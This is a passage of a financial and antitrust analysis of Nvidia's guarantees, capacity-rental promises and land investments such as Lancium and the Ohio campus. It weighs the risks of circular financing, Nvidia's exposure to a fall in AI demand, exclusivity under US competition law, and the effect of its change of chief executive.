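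The charge best fits an arrangement that Nvidia introduced in the July quarter. An AI cloud buys Nvidia's systems, and Nvidia promises to rent the computing capacity itself, typically for six years, if nobody else wants it. The AI cloud can take capacity back whenever another customer will pay more, and Nvidia may then receive a share of the income. Nvidia sells the chips but keeps much of the risk that no one will want to use them. By the end of July, it had made $36 billion of these promises.

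Nvidia responds, as it does when defending the Ohio guarantees, that the demand is real and its smaller customers lack only credit. In its July-quarter report, it adds that it commits money only when it can see customer demand, and that it expects the big cloud companies to keep securing their own sites. In August, Nvidia (2026) also argued that demand had spread from one lab driving construction a year earlier to several labs growing in parallel.

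This is convincing for hyperscalers, which supplied $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in the October quarter and can mostly pay for their purchases themselves. It is less convincing for the other $47.5 billion, which came from AI clouds, industry and other businesses and had almost tripled in a year. Nvidia's revenue tables do not show how much of it came from companies that Nvidia had funded or guaranteed. Nvidia also estimates in its report that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers. Nvidia does not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in those words.

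Outside investors could provide a better test, because under Nvidia's $500 billion plan with asset managers they would judge each project for themselves. The test would be weaker where Nvidia agreed to cover part of a project's fall in value, which it says it may do.

The charge doesn't fit Lancium well, because Lancium spends its money on land, transformers and substations, so none of Nvidia's investment comes directly back as revenue. Nvidia sells chips at a Lancium site only if a builder leases the site, a tenant signs for the building, and the tenant chooses Nvidia. By then, others will have paid for almost everything. At $50 billion per gigawatt, filling Lancium's 15 GW pipeline would cost at least $750 billion, and Nvidia's $3 billion is 0.4% of that.

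Circular financing could still arise through a tenant. If an AI cloud company rented a hall on a Lancium campus and Nvidia had promised to take the company's unsold capacity, Nvidia would be supporting both the landlord and the tenant. The chip sale would then depend on Nvidia's money much more than if Nvidia had only invested in Lancium.

### What a fall in AI demand would cost

GfxSpeak's *Nvidia reports Q2’26–FY’27 earnings* observes that Nvidia's strategy secures power and customers but increases its exposure to their finances. That exposure varies greatly from deal to deal.

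| Deal | Most Nvidia could lose | How it would lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Lancium | $3 billion | The shares become worthless |
| Ohio guarantees | $105 billion, none of it before 2028 | OpenAI stops paying and nobody else takes the buildings |
| Guarantees for AI clouds | $2.8 billion, after $712 million that the AI clouds have set aside | AI clouds stop paying their landlords |
| Promises to rent AI clouds' capacity | $36 billion, mostly over six years | No other customer wants the capacity |
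| Leases meant for others | $20 billion over about 15 years | No one takes over the leases |
| Shares held in July, including CoreWeave and Nebius | $99 billion | All the companies fail |
| Orders to suppliers | $390 billion | Nvidia pays for parts and can use none of them |

Nvidia is unlikely to lose the full amounts. Even in a slump, Lancium would own land with grid connections, and someone would buy most of the chip parts. Nvidia would probably never have to pay the conditional $1 billion for more Lancium shares. Excluding the supplier orders, the amounts in the table total about $266 billion, or roughly a year of net income at the October quarter's rate. But a fall in AI demand would reduce the income Nvidia needs to cover losses, and would probably cause losses on most of these items at once.

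Nvidia's orders from suppliers are the biggest risk. In early 2025 it took a $4.5 billion charge for unwanted stock and orders after US export rules stopped it from selling one chip, the H20, to China. If Nvidia had to write off a tenth of its present orders, it would lose $39 billion, 13 times the whole Lancium investment. Some of its agreements allow it to cancel or postpone orders, which would reduce the loss.

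Nvidia also faces the risk that customers won't pay for chips they have already received. Customers owed Nvidia $63.1 billion at the end of July, up from $38.5 billion in January, partly because the company had given some large customers with strong credit more time to pay. Five direct customers owed 70% of this.

Nvidia had $56.6 billion in cash and bonds at the end of July, and it could save about $20 billion a quarter by stopping share buybacks. Its stakes in listed companies would be less useful in an emergency, because it had agreed not to sell $36.9 billion of them for the time being and a slump that hurt Nvidia would probably lower their prices too.

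### Can Nvidia keep rivals off powered land?

A chipmaker that controls land can reserve it for its own chips, as Nvidia has done in Ohio. It can also bid up the price of sites, making rivals' customers pay more or wait longer. Nvidia has no known right to exclude other companies' chips from Lancium's campuses.

Google and Amazon are hard to shut out this way because they design AI chips, build their own data centres and can borrow cheaply. AMD is more exposed because it depends on other companies to house its chips, though its largest known customers include Meta, which can also build its own data centres. The most vulnerable rival would be a newer chip designer whose customers have weak credit. Those customers need a guarantee like the one OpenAI received in Ohio, and few chipmakers could offer one.

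The clearest sign that Nvidia has tried to keep a rival out is the deposit it reportedly paid at Abilene to block AMD's chips.

Nvidia's supplier orders may hurt rivals more than its land deals do. AMD's customers can look for another site, but only three companies make nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. If Nvidia has reserved much of their output for several years, a rival could have a powered building but too few chips to fill it.

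### Exclusive deals under competition law

American law doesn't ban exclusive deals outright. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Section 2 forbids a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding competitors instead of offering a better product. The Clayton Act bars share purchases that may substantially lessen competition, and it can apply to a minority stake such as Nvidia's in Lancium. A court would probably regard a 90% share of AI processors as monopoly power, so it would examine Nvidia's deals more strictly than the same deals by AMD.

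In *Tampa Electric v. Nashville Coal* (1961), the leading case on exclusive contracts, a utility had agreed to buy all the coal for a power station from one supplier for 20 years, the same length as OpenAI's leases in Ohio. The Supreme Court allowed the contract because it closed less than 1% of the market to other suppliers. In *United States v. Microsoft* (2001), an appeals court wrote that exclusive contracts must usually close roughly 40% or 50% of the market to violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but that a monopolist's contracts can violate Section 2 by closing less.

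The Ohio exclusivity clause falls well below that. The first 4.25 GW of IT load needs about 4.9 GW of power including cooling and losses. Berkeley Lab's central forecast implies about 104 GW of new American data-centre connections between 2024 and 2030, so the clause closes about 5% of that capacity to Nvidia's rivals. Counting the rest of the Ohio campus and all 19 GW at Lancium as exclusive too would raise the share to 27%, but that estimate is far too high because Lancium's tenants can choose their chips and much of its pipeline will open after 2030.

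A rival would argue for a narrower market, such as large sites that can connect within a few years and that anyone can lease. That definition would exclude hyperscalers' own sites and raise Nvidia's share, especially in Texas, where Lancium's pipeline is large compared with the first batch of connections. A case against Nvidia could therefore depend mostly on how the court defined the market.

Preferred access is easier to defend in court than exclusivity. If Nvidia could propose tenants to Lancium first, AMD's customers could still get a site by paying more. But courts look at how an arrangement works in practice, and may treat it as exclusive if its terms make choosing a rival too expensive.

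The orders for memory would be harder to challenge. In *Weyerhaeuser v. Ross-Simmons* (2007), a sawmill company was accused of bidding up the price of logs to ruin a competitor. The Supreme Court required proof that the buyer had paid so much that it sold its products at a loss, and that it was likely to recover the loss later. Nvidia's gross margin is above 70%, so it is far from selling at a loss.

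Nvidia's best defence is that its money adds data centres that would not otherwise exist. American courts weigh such benefits against the harm to competition, and a rival can answer that a less restrictive deal would have produced the same benefit. In Ohio, Nvidia's guarantee may well have made the campus possible, but Nvidia could have charged a fee for the guarantee and left OpenAI free to choose which chips to use. At Lancium, the claim of extra capacity is weaker because other investors were interested, but the deal also has no known exclusivity terms that Nvidia would need to justify.

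This defence is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's answer on circular finance. If nobody else would have financed the Ohio campus, Nvidia's own credit made possible the sale of the chips that OpenAI installs there. If others would have financed it, the guarantee added little capacity and mainly secured exclusivity. Nvidia could reasonably reply that it sped up a project that lenders would have backed later, but then it could claim only to have added the capacity some years earlier.

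According to the July-quarter report, competition regulators in the European Union, the United States, Britain, China and South Korea have sent Nvidia broad requests for information about how it allocates scarce chips, its investments in companies that develop AI models, and its agreements with customers, suppliers and partners. These topics are broad enough to include the Ohio guarantees, although Nvidia's description does not mention land or power. Receiving such a request does not mean that Nvidia has been accused of wrongdoing.

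China's regulator has gone further, but on a different matter. In September 2025 it made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions for buying Mellanox, a networking company, by selling weaker products to Chinese customers. Nvidia says US export rules required it to do so.

### The change of chief executive

Huang resigned in November 2026 after reports about his private relationships. Colette Kress became interim chief executive while remaining finance chief. She is therefore responsible for both pursuing deals like Lancium and controlling their cost, which leaves more of the oversight to the board. The chairman, Harvey Jones, said the board had no intention of bringing Huang back (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). The search for a permanent successor has begun, according to *英伟达财报电话会* (2026) from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网.

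Kress told analysts on 17 November that "it's business as usual at Nvidia". This suggests that the investments will continue, but she was describing the whole company and made no commitment on land and power. Her sales forecast is stronger evidence. She raised expected revenue growth for the year to January 2028 from 70% to 75%, Wheatley reports. If Nvidia meets its $130 billion revenue target for the current quarter, 75% growth would take its revenue from about $424 billion this year to more than $740 billion next year. Nvidia can't sell that much unless its customers open many more data centres, so Kress has a strong reason to keep looking for sites.

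A new chief executive could not easily undo most of what Nvidia has signed. The Ohio guarantees will bind the company for up to 20 years after each lease begins, and Nvidia will presumably owe Lancium the further $1 billion if enough campuses meet their thresholds. Kress or her successor can still decide whether to guarantee the second half of the Ohio campus, use the right to buy IREN's shares, and invest in more power developers.
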